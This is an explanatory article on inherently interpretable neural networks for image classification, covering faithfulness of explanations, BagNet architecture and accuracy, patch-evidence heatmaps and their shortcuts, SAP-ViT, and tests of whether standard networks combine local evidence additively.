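# Neural networks built to be interpretable: BagNets, self-explaining networks, deep k-nearest neighbours and their successors

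## What it means to build interpretability into a network

A neural network that classifies images uses billions of multiplications and additions to turn the pixels of a photograph into a label such as "Siberian husky". Nothing in ordinary training makes these calculations understandable to a person. An inherently interpretable network is structured so that people can read a specified part of its decision process without a separate explanation method. Most such designs date from 2018 or later. A BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image. A self-explaining neural network (SENN) computes a weighted sum of concepts, which are features meant for people to understand. Deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN) compares a new input with the training examples that most resemble it inside the network. All of them modify a standard classifier.

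### How a standard image classifier works

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet family of networks. The 50-layer version, ResNet-50, is still commonly used for comparison. It takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. The first layer slides 64 filters, each 7 × 7 pixels, across the image in steps of two pixels. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixel values under it by learned weights and adds up the products, which gives a grid of 112 × 112 positions with 64 numbers at each. Later layers process the previous layer's output in much the same way, and between layers the network sets negative numbers to zero. The grid shrinks in stages to 7 × 7, while the list of numbers at each position grows to 2,048.

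The vector of numbers by which a layer describes an input is that layer's representation of the input. ResNet-50 averages its last grid over the 49 positions, so that 2,048 numbers represent the whole image. A final layer computes 1,000 different weighted sums of those numbers, one for each class the network knows. The score that a class gets in this way is its logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities $p$ that add up to one:

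$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network with three classes outputs logits of 4 for husky, 2 for wolf and 1 for flute. Softmax gives husky a probability of 84%, wolf 11% and flute 4%. If the husky logit rises to 5, its probability rises to 94%. Raising only the husky logit by one always multiplies the odds of husky against any other class by about 2.7, but the change in percentage points depends on the other logits. Evidence adds up in logits but not in probabilities, so designs that explain a prediction as a sum add before the softmax.

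ResNet-50 ends with an average followed by a weighted sum, which can be split exactly into 49 contributions, one for each position of the grid. These contributions do not show how much each part of the image mattered, because each one can depend on every pixel. A unit's receptive field, the region of the input that can influence it, widens with every layer. Based on the filter sizes and step lengths that He and colleagues list, it is more than 400 pixels across by the last layers, wider than the image itself.

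Tracing a contribution back to separate pixels also requires choosing how to divide the credit among them. Suppose that a unit inside the network computes max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), where *a* is 1 if the image has a pointed ear and *b* is 1 if it has a muzzle. The unit outputs 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. One could reasonably attribute all, half or none of that 1 to the ear, because the ear's effect depends on the muzzle. A deep network stacks many layers of such units, so the effect of one part of the image depends on all the others.

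### Explanations added afterwards and explanations built in

A person who wants to know why ResNet-50 chose "husky" has to use a separate method. An explanation computed this way, after training, is called post-hoc, and it may misdescribe the network. For images, the best-known kind is the saliency map, a heat map over the pixels. A common way to make one is to compute the gradient of the class score, which is how fast the score would change with a tiny change in each pixel, and highlight the pixels where it is largest. Lipton (2016) warned in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that such a map holds only locally, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

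Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matched the original model perfectly would equal it, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell when. Even close agreement can mislead. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she discusses, so an explanation model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, even though the original never uses race. For images, she shows heat maps of one dog photograph that look essentially the same for the class "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

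The argument that every explanation must be wrong applies to methods that approximate the network with a separate model. It applies less well to saliency maps, because a gradient is an exact property of the network, though it explains much less about why the network made a prediction than people take it to. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces the difficulty in both cases to standard training, which optimises prediction without tying the quantities an explanation would report to the prediction itself.

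An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what determined the prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that faithfulness must be kept separate from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights would help users, because sensible-looking ones go with correct answers, but they have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement.

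One common test is erasure, which deletes the parts that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes. This works cleanly only if the parts contribute independently. In the ear-and-muzzle unit, deleting either part removes the whole output, so erasure would give each of them full credit.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018), which introduced SENN, made stability one of three requirements for explanations. In the experiments in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), the post-hoc methods of the time did poorly on it. Stability can conflict with faithfulness. If a network processes two almost identical images differently, a faithful explanation has to differ between them, and a stable one would hide the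 difference. An explanation that never changed would be perfectly stable but useless. Instability is clearly a fault only when the network processes both images in the same way.

According to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), an explanation is part of the computation only if its interpretable components lie on the path to the output, so that changing them changes the output. For example, when a logit is a sum of interpretable terms, raising one term by 0.5 raises the logit by 0.5. A saliency map doesn't meet this criterion because editing the map leaves the prediction unchanged.

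The test is necessary but weak, since the hidden units of an ordinary ResNet-50 also pass it. A component must also mean something to the reader, and the reader must know what else affects the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other. They use attention, a mechanism that assigns weights to parts of an input, such as the words of a sentence, as a cautionary example. Several researchers took these weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether the explanation was faithful.

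Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. They prefer to speak of degrees of faithfulness. Their objection applies only in part to a network designed to compute its output as a sum, because the terms are the exact numbers that the network added. The terms still don't show how the network computed each of them.

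### Why linear regression is readable

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola begin from linear regression, the simplest model that people commonly call interpretable. Suppose that a model predicts the price of a flat, in thousands of euros, from its area in square metres and its distance from the centre in kilometres:

price = 100 + 2 × area − 10 × distance

For a flat of 80 square metres that lies 3 kilometres out, the prediction is 100 + 160 − 30 = 230. This line of arithmetic is both the calculation and the explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give three reasons why a person can read it. The inputs, area and distance, are measured quantities with a clear meaning. Each weight has a sign and a size, so a reader can see that distance lowers the price and by how much. The contributions are added together, so the −30 for distance stays the same whatever the area is.

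Each of these can fail separately. If we replace −10 × distance with −0.125 × area × distance, this flat still comes out at 230. But each kilometre now subtracts 10 for a flat of 80 square metres and 5 for one of 40, and the −30 belongs to neither input alone. The ear-and-muzzle unit has the same fault. If we keep the plain sum but change the inputs to the brightness of 50,000 pixels (a 224 × 224 image has slightly more), every weight still has a sign and the sum is still exact. But no single pixel means anything to a person, who would rather describe an image in terms of strokes, textures or shapes.

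Lipton adds two warnings that apply even when all three conditions hold. A linear model with enough inputs is too large for anyone to understand as a whole, and a compact neural network may be more transparent. Each weight also depends on the model's other inputs. In his example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. A reader can therefore understand how the model uses vaccination in its calculation and still draw the wrong conclusion about how vaccines affect flu risk.

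### Three ways to keep some of this in a deep network

A linear model on raw pixels classifies photographs poorly. Designers who want both accuracy and interpretability therefore keep the deep network and constrain one part of it.

One option is to restrict the input available to each part of the network. BagNets keep the final average and weighted sum of ResNet-50, but each term can depend only on a small patch of the image. Each term is therefore the contribution of that patch alone, unaffected by the rest of the image. How the network turns the patch into a number remains as obscure as in ResNet-50.

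Another approach is to let the network use the whole input but restrict how it combines the parts. SENN computes a weighted sum of concepts, with weights that may change from one input to the next. Concept bottleneck models first predict named concepts, then predict the label from those concepts. B-cos networks use layers that combine into a single linear map for any given image. Each design gives the reader a simple last step or a simple summary, but the ingredients come from a deep network. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, caution that a separate structure for contributions does not by itself make them meaningful. Without further constraints, the contributions may encode spurious correlations or the kind of feature interactions that the sum seemed to exclude.

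The remaining option ties the decision to training examples rather than to signed weights on input features. Lipton describes an early post-hoc version, which finds the *k* training examples whose representations in a hidden layer are closest to that of a new image (its nearest neighbours) and shows them to the user as similar cases. These neighbours only illustrate the prediction if the usual final layer makes it, but they become part of the computation if their labels decide it. DkNN and other nearest-neighbour classifiers build on this idea, and prototype networks use a related one in which the network learns its own reference examples. A person can check which examples counted, but it is harder to tell why the network placed them close to the new image, because the distance comes from the opaque layers below.

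### What to ask of each design

No person can follow any of these networks from end to end, so a claim that one is interpretable has to specify which part is. Lipton asked that every claim of interpretability fix a specific definition. His strictest version requires that a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, which rules out any network the size of ResNet-50. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) treat interpretability as a matter of degree. They call a model interpretable to a user if the user, reasoning in their own terms, reaches the same results as the model from the same inputs. A model may meet this definition for only some inputs, or only for some users, such as experts. Checking every possible input is infeasible even for tiny images, because 10 × 10 black-or-white pixels already allow about 10<sup>30</sup>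 different pictures. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the check has to use a much smaller set of meaningful variables, which someone has to specify.

To evaluate any such design, we need to know what a person can read from it exactly, what stays opaque, and how its accuracy compares with that of a matched baseline, meaning a standard network of similar size trained on the same data with the same recipe. Researchers disagree about whether interpretability has to reduce accuracy, and comparisons without a matched baseline cannot settle the question.

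Most of the accuracy figures come from three image collections. ImageNet has over 14 million labelled photographs, but researchers mostly use the 1,000-class portion from its annual challenge, which has 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) documents the challenge. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, each 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes that include cats, ships and trucks. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels.

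Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the model's first guess is correct. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the right class is among the model's first five guesses, which suits ImageNet because many of its classes are similar. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning top-5 error in the ImageNet challenge fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained human. MNIST is far easier than ImageNet, so a design that matches a standard network's accuracy on digits may still be much less accurate on photographs.

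Kaiming He and colleagues ran an exemplary matched comparison to test the shortcut connections that define a ResNet, which add the input of a group of layers to its output. They trained 34-layer networks with and without shortcuts. Both networks had the same number of weights and needed almost the same amount of computation. Top-1 error on ImageNet was 25.03% with shortcuts and 28.54% without, and the shortcuts are the only plausible reason for the gap.

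Comparisons across papers are seldom this clean. *Stimulative Training++* (2023) notes that different papers report different baseline accuracies for the same ResNet-50. Training methods alone can change accuracy considerably. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) trained an unchanged ResNet-50 with newer methods and reached 80.4% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet without extra data. Comparing an interpretable network trained with these methods to a ResNet-50 figure from 2015 would therefore understate any accuracy lost to interpretability, while training it with the 2015 recipe and comparing it to the 80.4% would overstate the loss.

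## BagNets: classifying an image by adding up evidence from small patches

Before deep learning, the most successful classifiers for large image collections counted small pieces of a picture and ignored where the pieces were. These bag-of-features models are named after the bag-of-words method for text, which describes a document by how often each entry in a fixed vocabulary occurs in it, with near-synonyms such as "gigantic" and "enormous" counted as one entry. A bag-of-features model does the same with visual words, which are clusters of similar small image features. It might count 14 pieces of striped fur and 3 of blue sky in an image, and a classifier predicts the label from these counts. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) puts the top-5 accuracy of such models and their extensions on ImageNet at up to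 75%.

If the classifier is linear, a piece of striped fur raises the score for "tiger" by the same amount whatever else is in the image. Brendel and Bethge designed BagNet to keep this property while letting a deep network learn the features.

### From ResNet-50 to BagNet

A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with a much smaller receptive field. After its first layer, ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, each with a 3 × 3 convolution between two 1 × 1 convolutions. A 3 × 3 filter widens the receptive field because it combines the numbers at one position of the grid with those at the eight positions around it. A 1 × 1 filter uses only the numbers at a single position, so the receptive field stays the same size. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of the 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters and changed a few of the step lengths. They built BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33, each named for the side of its largest receptive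 field in pixels.

These sizes follow from the filters that remain. BagNet-33 has five layers with 3 × 3 filters, one at the start and one in each of the network's four stages. Each filter reaches one grid position further on every side. The positions lie 1 pixel apart for the first two of these layers, then 2, 4 and 8 pixels apart as the grid shrinks. Starting from a single pixel, the side of the receptive field is therefore

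$$1 + 2 \times (1 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 33$$

Changing the last of the five filters to 1 × 1 as well makes each patch 17 × 17 pixels, and changing the last two makes it 9 × 9.

A prediction by BagNet-33 then takes four steps:

1. The network computes 2,048 numbers at each of 24 × 24 positions, which lie eight pixels apart. The numbers at a position depend only on one patch of 33 × 33 pixels.
2. A linear classifier turns each patch's 2,048 numbers into 1,000 scores, one for each class. The scores for one class, laid out on the grid, form a heatmap of the evidence for that class.
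3. The network averages each heatmap, which gives the logit of the class.
4. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Brendel and Bethge explain in their code repository, *bag of local features models*, that users apply a BagNet to the whole image like any other network. Its small filters, they say, have the same effect as splitting the image into patches. For that reason, Djoumessi and colleagues, who later built the prototype network Proto-BagNet on this design, call it "implicitly patch-based".

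### Why the heatmap adds up to the logit

ResNet-50 averages the representations first and classifies the average. BagNet classifies every patch and averages the scores. The two orders give the same result because both operations are linear. Let $h_i$ be the representation of patch $i$, $N$ the number of patches, $W$ the classifier's weights, with one row for each class, and $b$ a constant for each class. Then

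$$z = W\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i\right) + b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(W h_i + b\right)$$

The weights can move inside the sum, and averaging $N$ copies of $b$ gives $b$ again.

In a small example, an image has three patches and two possible classes, tench (a large freshwater fish) and goldfish. Each patch is represented by two numbers instead of 2,048. The tench weights are 2 and −1, the goldfish weights are 0 and 2, and both constants are zero.

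| | Representation | Evidence for tench | Evidence for goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | (3, 0) | 6 | 0 |
| Patch B | (1, 2) | 0 | 4 |
| Patch C | (2, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| Average | (2, 1) | 3 | 2 |

Averaging the evidence columns gives logits of 3 for tench and 2 for goldfish. Applying the weights to the average representation (2, 1) gives the same logits, since 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 and 2 × 1 = 2. With a nonlinear classifier, the two results would differ. A classifier that squared the first number of each representation, for instance, would give 4 for the average representation but an average of about 4.7 over the patches.

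Softmax gives tench a probability of 73%. If we swap patch A for one with no evidence for either class, the logits become 1 and 2, and the prediction changes to goldfish. We can work this out from the table without running the network again.

Patch B has a tench score of 0, so a tench heatmap would show it as neutral, but it counts heavily against tench because it adds 4 to the goldfish column. Softmax compares the classes with one another, so the choice between two of them depends on the difference in their evidence. For tench against goldfish, the differences are +6 for patch A, −4 for patch B and +1 for patch C, with an average of +1. Subtracting one class's heatmap from the other's therefore shows why a BagNet preferred one of them. With 1,000 classes, the winning class has 999 possible rivals, and its heatmap alone doesn't show the evidence for any of them.

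### Accuracy and speed

BagNet-33 reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% on ImageNet, and BagNet-17 reached 80.5%. Brendel and Bethge compare BagNet-17 to AlexNet, which won the ImageNet challenge in 2012 and turned computer vision towards deep learning. *StableTTA* (2026) lists AlexNet at 79.1% top-5 with standard published weights. BagNet-17's match with AlexNet is surprising because each patch of 17 × 17 pixels covers about 0.6% of a 224 × 224 image, and the network adds up the evidence from these patches without regard to their arrangement.

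Top-5 accuracy makes BagNets look closer to ResNet-50 than they are. For top-1 accuracy, the best source is berenslab's *BagNets v2*, which updates the code and includes newly trained models. Brendel and Bethge trained BagNets with the default ImageNet script of torchvision, PyTorch's image library, and PyTorch's *resnet50* documentation gives scores for a ResNet-50 that the library's developers trained with a simple recipe, so the comparison is close to like for like.

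| Network | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, simple recipe | 76.1% | 92.9% |
| BagNet-33, original weights | 66.7% | 87.0% |
| BagNet-33, retrained | 65.5% | 86.3% |
| BagNet-17, retrained | 58.3% | 80.8% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 79.1% |
| BagNet-9, retrained | 46.1% | 70.4% |

BagNet-33 with its original weights is 9.4 points behind ResNet-50 in top-1 accuracy and 5.9 points behind in top-5. The small receptive field may not account for the whole gap. A 1 × 1 filter has a ninth of the weights of a 3 × 3 filter, so BagNet-33 is also a smaller network. Brendel and Bethge also started training with a learning rate (the size of each correction to the weights) of 0.01, a tenth of what He and colleagues used for ResNets. A different rate might have suited BagNets better.

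PyTorch's newer recipe brings ResNet-50 to 80.9% top-1, but how much BagNets would gain from the same recipe is unknown.

The original models also lose accuracy when a graphics card calculates with fewer digits, because some layers have weights close to zero that contribute almost nothing to the prediction but add noise. In berenslab's tests, the top-1 accuracy of BagNet-33 fell from 66.7% at full precision to 64.2% in TF32, a faster format that newer versions of PyTorch use by default on recent cards, and to 58.0% with mixed 16-bit precision. The retrained version stays at 65.5% in all three formats. Anyone who reruns the original model on modern hardware may therefore mistake the effect of rounding for a weakness in the design.

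BagNets are also slower than ResNet-50. Brendel and Bethge measured about 155 images a second for all three BagNet sizes, against 570 for ResNet-50. They attribute the difference to BagNets' larger grids. The last grid has 576 positions in BagNet-33 and 49 in ResNet-50.

*Learning When and Where to Zoom with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a way to process fewer patches. A second network looks at a low-resolution copy of the image and selects which patches to process. On CIFAR-10, a BagNet that used all 16 patches of each image reached 85.6% accuracy. With selection, accuracy was 77.4% before the two networks were trained jointly. After joint training, it was 92.7%, with an average of 8.5 patches used per image. Selection also makes the model somewhat less interpretable, because the score is still a sum over the chosen patches, but whether a patch is included depends on the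 whole image.

### What the heatmaps exposed

Brendel and Bethge drew heatmaps for ten randomly chosen test images. Most of the evidence lay on the outlines of objects or on predictive details, such as the glowing edges of a carved pumpkin. Eyes and legs were important for animals, and the forest behind a deer contributed almost no evidence.

They then searched all the validation images for the patches that scored highest for a given class. For tench, many of these patches showed human fingers against a greenish background. Anglers often pose holding their catch, so a hand in an ImageNet photo is good evidence of a tench. A model that relies on this cue could fail to recognise a tench in a river, and its ImageNet accuracy would not reveal the problem.

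Other classes had similar shortcuts. The strongest evidence for a book jacket was printed text, which also appears on T-shirts and websites. Typewriter keys counted as evidence for a handheld computer. Patches for "flamingo" showed beaks, which storks also have, and patches for "groom" showed where a suit meets the neck.

The same method can explain individual errors. BagNet-33 classified a photograph of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple, and the three strongest patches showed the curved green edges of sliced cucumber. It also classified a miniskirt with large letters on it as a book jacket. In both cases, a person who sees only the patches can understand the mistake.

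The location and score of each patch are exact, but "fingers" is a human description of what the patches have in common. The score might depend on skin colour, the green background or both, and the heatmap doesn't show which. Finding out would require altering the patches and checking how the scores change.

Brendel and Bethge also tested how much the exact patch scores matter. They set each score in BagNet-33 to one if it was above a threshold and to zero otherwise, so the network only counted the patches that passed. At some thresholds, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4% of its normal value. BagNet-33 therefore works much like the old bag-of-features models. Small differences in colour on the heatmap seldom decide the outcome, so for most images a reader can concentrate on where the strong patches are and how many there are.

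### What a BagNet does not explain

The explanation shows how much each patch contributes to the decision, but not how the network computes that contribution from the patch's pixels. A colour patch of 33 × 33 pixels still contains 3,267 numbers. Reducing the patch size *q* leaves less to explain but makes the model less accurate. A 9 × 9 patch has only 243 numbers, and BagNet-9 misclassifies more than half of the ImageNet images.

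A heatmap also looks sharper than it is. Its cells are eight pixels apart, so people naturally read each one as a small square of the image, but a cell's evidence may come from anywhere in a patch of 33 × 33 pixels. Neighbouring patches overlap, and away from the edges every pixel belongs to at least 16 of them. The sum therefore gives the exact contribution of each patch, but not of each pixel. If two changes to an image are more than *q* pixels apart, their effects on each logit add up exactly, but closer changes can fall within the same patch, where they may interact.

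A BagNet does not use information about how the parts of an object fit together beyond the size of a patch. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would be better evidence of a bike for such a model than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle, because the frame and saddle need not be there. *Shape or Texture* (2021) estimated how many units in the last stage of each network encode shape and how many encode texture. BagNets had more texture units than ResNet-50, and BagNets with smaller receptive fields had fewer shape units.

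Averaging also makes small objects harder to recognise. An object that fills 20 of 576 patches must produce very strong evidence to outweigh the other 556, which also receive a score for every class. The network has no "background" class for an empty patch of sky.

Small patches do, however, help defend against attacks in which a printed sticker placed in a scene is meant to make a classifier fail. In a BagNet, the sticker can affect only the patches that overlap it, and *PatchGuard* (2020) builds a defence on this. The defence also has to mask suspicious evidence, because a BagNet averages patch scores without limiting their size, so a few very large scores could still change the result.

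### Why a sum is not enough without locality

ResNet-50's logits are also exact sums over positions. A class activation map, introduced by Zhou and colleagues in 2015, shows the 49 contributions to one class's logit as a heatmap. Brendel and Bethge object that each cell depends on the whole image, so it is unclear how the map relates to the pixels.

If every position of the grid can depend on the entire image, the network could add a vector to the representation at one position and subtract it at another. This would change the heatmap but leave the average, and therefore the logits and accuracy, the same, so training would not favour either version. A BagNet cannot shift evidence between distant patches in this way, because neither patch's score depends on the other's pixels.

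Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, measured how far evidence spreads in standard networks. Using photographs with a box marking the object, he applied each network's classifier to every cell of its last grid and checked whether the top prediction for any cell outside the box was the object's class. He then covered the object and repeated the test. Two of the networks, Swin and MaxViT, are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and represent each by a vector called a token. Their attention layers pass information between tokens, so after several layers a token can reflect the whole image.

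| Network | Images with the object's class in the background | Same, with the object covered |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| Swin | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT | 90.3% | 37.9% |

In the two transformers, most of the apparent background evidence disappeared when the object did, so it must have come from the object. A reader of the heatmap would have wrongly concluded that the network relied on the background. The background evidence in ResNet-50 changed much less, so its cells seem to depend mainly on nearby pixels, even though their receptive field extends further.

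Karjauv warns that covering an object makes the image unnatural, which can itself change the scores. In a photograph of a garden spider, covering the spider caused some cells that showed only web to switch from "spider web" to "garden spider". This experiment is unnecessary with a BagNet, because covering the object leaves the score of every patch that does not touch it exactly the same.

Maps without strict locality can still be useful. In 94.3% of the photographs, at least one ResNet-50 cell on the object ranked the right class first. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that are very hard for standard classifiers, ResNet-50 classified only 7.2% correctly, but at least one cell ranked the right class first in 38.9%. Requiring only one correct cell is a lenient standard, but the difference suggests that averaging often obscures good local evidence. BagNets average in the same way and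 probably have the same problem.

#### A transformer with an additive score

Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026), in *SAP-ViT*, built a vision transformer for medical images whose logits are sums over patches. Standard vision transformers usually classify from one extra token that gathers information from the whole image. SAP-ViT uses the final patch tokens instead. If $e_i$ is the final token of patch $i$ and $W_c$ holds the weights for class $c$, the logit is

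$$\ell_c = b_c + \sum_i \alpha_i W_c^{\top} e_i$$

A small network computes a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into the weights $\alpha_i$, which add up to one. Training rewards the model for concentrating this weight on a few patches.

On four medical datasets, SAP-ViT was more accurate than a standard vision transformer with the same configuration and training, scoring 99.3% against 97.3% on brain scans and 87.8% against 78.0% on breast ultrasound. The size of the ultrasound lead is uncertain because that dataset has only 780 images and the standard model's results varied widely between runs. Still, there is no sign that the additive score made the model less accurate.

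The sum is a weaker explanation than a BagNet's. Each $e_i$ mixes information from many patches, and because the weights add up to one, a larger weight for one patch means smaller weights for others. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the mixing and train a separate module to estimate which input patches influenced the most heavily weighted tokens. They describe its output as approximate, with no guarantee that it recovers the true causes. The map a doctor would see comes from this module, not from the exact terms in the formula. The map is also the same for every class, because the module selects tokens by $\alpha_i$ alone.

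To test the maps, Zhang and colleagues gradually deleted the highest-ranked regions from an image and, separately, inserted them into a masked one. With a good map, the network's confidence in its prediction falls quickly under deletion and rises quickly under insertion. The difference between the two scores averaged 0.216 for SAP-ViT and 0.143 for the best post-hoc method, LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered copies of an image. SAP-ViT's lead came from insertion. LIME had the better deletion score on all four datasets and the better combined score on pneumonia X-rays. The post-hoc methods were applied to the standard transformer, while SAP-ViT's maps explained SAP-ViT's own predictions, so the scores partly reflect differences between the two networks.

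#### When the map is upside down

Many researchers assume that each of a transformer's patch tokens describes what is at its position, so they interpret the tokens by applying the final classifier to each one. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) tested this assumption on dozens of trained models. For each image, it compared the average true-class score of the tokens on the object with that of the background tokens. If the assumption holds, the tokens on the object should score higher.

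In a common model called ViT-B/16, the object scored higher than the background in 98.4% of images. In a version that its developers had trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, the object scored higher in only 6.4%, so the map was usually inverted and highlighted the background. For another transformer, DeiT, the figure was 1.4% in the small version and 92.2% in the larger base version. All these models classified images well. The maps were also inverted for every model in the study that learns to match pictures with captions, including CLIP.

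Most of these classifiers predict from the extra token, so the prediction is not a sum of their patch scores. DINOv2 is closer to the pooled case, because its classifier also receives the average of the patch tokens. The object outscored the background in 63.5% of images in one large version and 41.1% in a variant with additional tokens, so using the patch tokens in the prediction did not ensure a sensible map.

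Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a model can predict well without producing a good map. They designed a classification task simple enough to solve exactly, in which one position in a row of numbers holds an object and the others hold noise. They found a family of weights for a one-layer transformer, controlled by a single number α. Every positive α, and every α of −1 or less, gives the optimal classifier with exactly the same logits. On average, the object scores higher than the background when α is positive, but lower when α is −1 or less. The difference shrinks towards zero as α grows very large in either direction. A training loss computed only from the logits is therefore the same for all these solutions.

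The proof covers a toy network that makes its prediction from the extra token, and it cannot be used to predict which kind of map a real model will have. Schaffer and colleagues studied that question by training small transformers on artificial images. The strength of the background noise had the largest influence, but models that differed only in the random starting point of training sometimes ended up with opposite maps.

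## Whether standard image networks also rely on local features

BagNets can classify most ImageNet photographs by adding up evidence from small patches. Brendel and Bethge reasoned that standard networks may work in much the same way, and claimed that many networks trained on ImageNet do so at least in part. If they are right, BagNets also help to explain networks that were not designed to be interpretable.

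They tested the claim on VGG-16, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169. The number in each name is the network's number of layers. VGG-16, from 2014, is the shallowest and least accurate of the four.

### Similar scores and similar errors

Brendel and Bethge first measured the Pearson correlation between the logits of BagNets and those of VGG-16 on the same images. This correlation is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. It was 0.70 for BagNet-9, 0.79 for BagNet-17 and 0.88 for BagNet-33.

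These are high values, but any two good classifiers give high scores to the correct class, so their logits correlate even if they use different features. BagNets with larger patches are also more accurate, and higher accuracy alone should bring their logits closer to VGG-16's. Brendel and Bethge call the correlation only a first hint. They also found that the classes on which BagNet-33 does badly tend to be hard for standard networks. The same objection applies, because some classes are hard for any classifier.

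### Scrambled images

A BagNet ignores how its patches are arranged. To test whether VGG-16 does too, Brendel and Bethge used a texture synthesis algorithm that Gatys and colleagues published in 2015. The algorithm measures how strongly each pair of hidden features is active together, on average across the image, and generates a new image with the same averages. The new image keeps the local details of the original but loses the overall shapes of its objects.

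VGG-16 classified 90.1% of the original images correctly and 79.4% of the texturised ones, many of which people find very hard to recognise. (These are presumably top-5 figures, because VGG-16's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is about 72%.) VGG-16 can therefore classify most images without the overall arrangement of their parts, although it may still use that arrangement in ordinary photographs.

The test also favours the network somewhat, since the algorithm preserves statistics of hidden features rather than what a person would choose to preserve. The test covers only VGG-16. The algorithm doesn't work for ResNets and DenseNets, for reasons researchers did not fully understand.

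### Masking parts separately and together

The additivity test examines how a network combines evidence. Let $\ell(x)$ be the logit of a class for image $x$, and let each $\delta_i$ be a change to a different region of the image. In a BagNet with patches of $q$ pixels, changes more than $q$ pixels apart satisfy

$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\big)$$

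The left side is the drop in the logit when all the changes are made at once. The right side is the sum of the drops when each change is made alone. Suppose hiding a dog's ear lowers a BagNet's husky logit by 2 and hiding its distant tail lowers it by 3. Hiding both then lowers it by 5. In a network that needs only one of the two parts, hiding either alone might not lower the logit at all, while hiding both lowers it by 5.

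Brendel and Bethge divided each image into squares of side $q$ and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour, which masked about a quarter of the image. For each network, they measured the correlation between the two sides of the equation. In VGG-16, parts of the image more than about 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. Interactions were stronger in the deeper and more accurate networks.

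This test is better evidence than the logit correlations because it tests the property that makes a BagNet interpretable. But a correlation ignores scale, so a network in which the joint effect was always twice the sum of the separate effects would still show a perfect correlation. The masked squares also grow with the distance between them, so the test can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of size.

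### Masking the patches that BagNets rank highest

Brendel and Bethge also tested whether standard networks depend on the same parts of an image as BagNets. They divided each image into 784 squares of 8 × 8 pixels, masked the 100 that a heatmap ranked highest, and measured the probability the network still gave its leading class. A lower probability meant that the heatmap was better at identifying the regions the network relied on.

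They compared BagNet heatmaps with those from four post-hoc methods. Saliency uses the gradient of the score, and integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The other two, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT, pass the score backwards through the layers and divide it among the inputs.

| Heatmap | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.369 | 0.528 | 0.602 | 0.589 |
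| Integrated gradients | 0.250 | 0.492 | 0.580 | 0.515 |
| ε-LRP | 0.326 | 0.545 | 0.614 | 0.571 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.162 | 0.379 | 0.479 | 0.423 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.158 | 0.281 | 0.394 | 0.339 |
| BagNet-17 | 0.151 | 0.263 | 0.371 | 0.326 |
| BagNet-33 | 0.193 | 0.291 | 0.393 | 0.359 |

On the three deeper networks, the heatmaps from every BagNet did better than all four post-hoc methods, even though those methods had full access to the network under test and the BagNet heatmaps came from a different network. On VGG-16, DeepLIFT did about as well as the smaller BagNets and better than BagNet-33.

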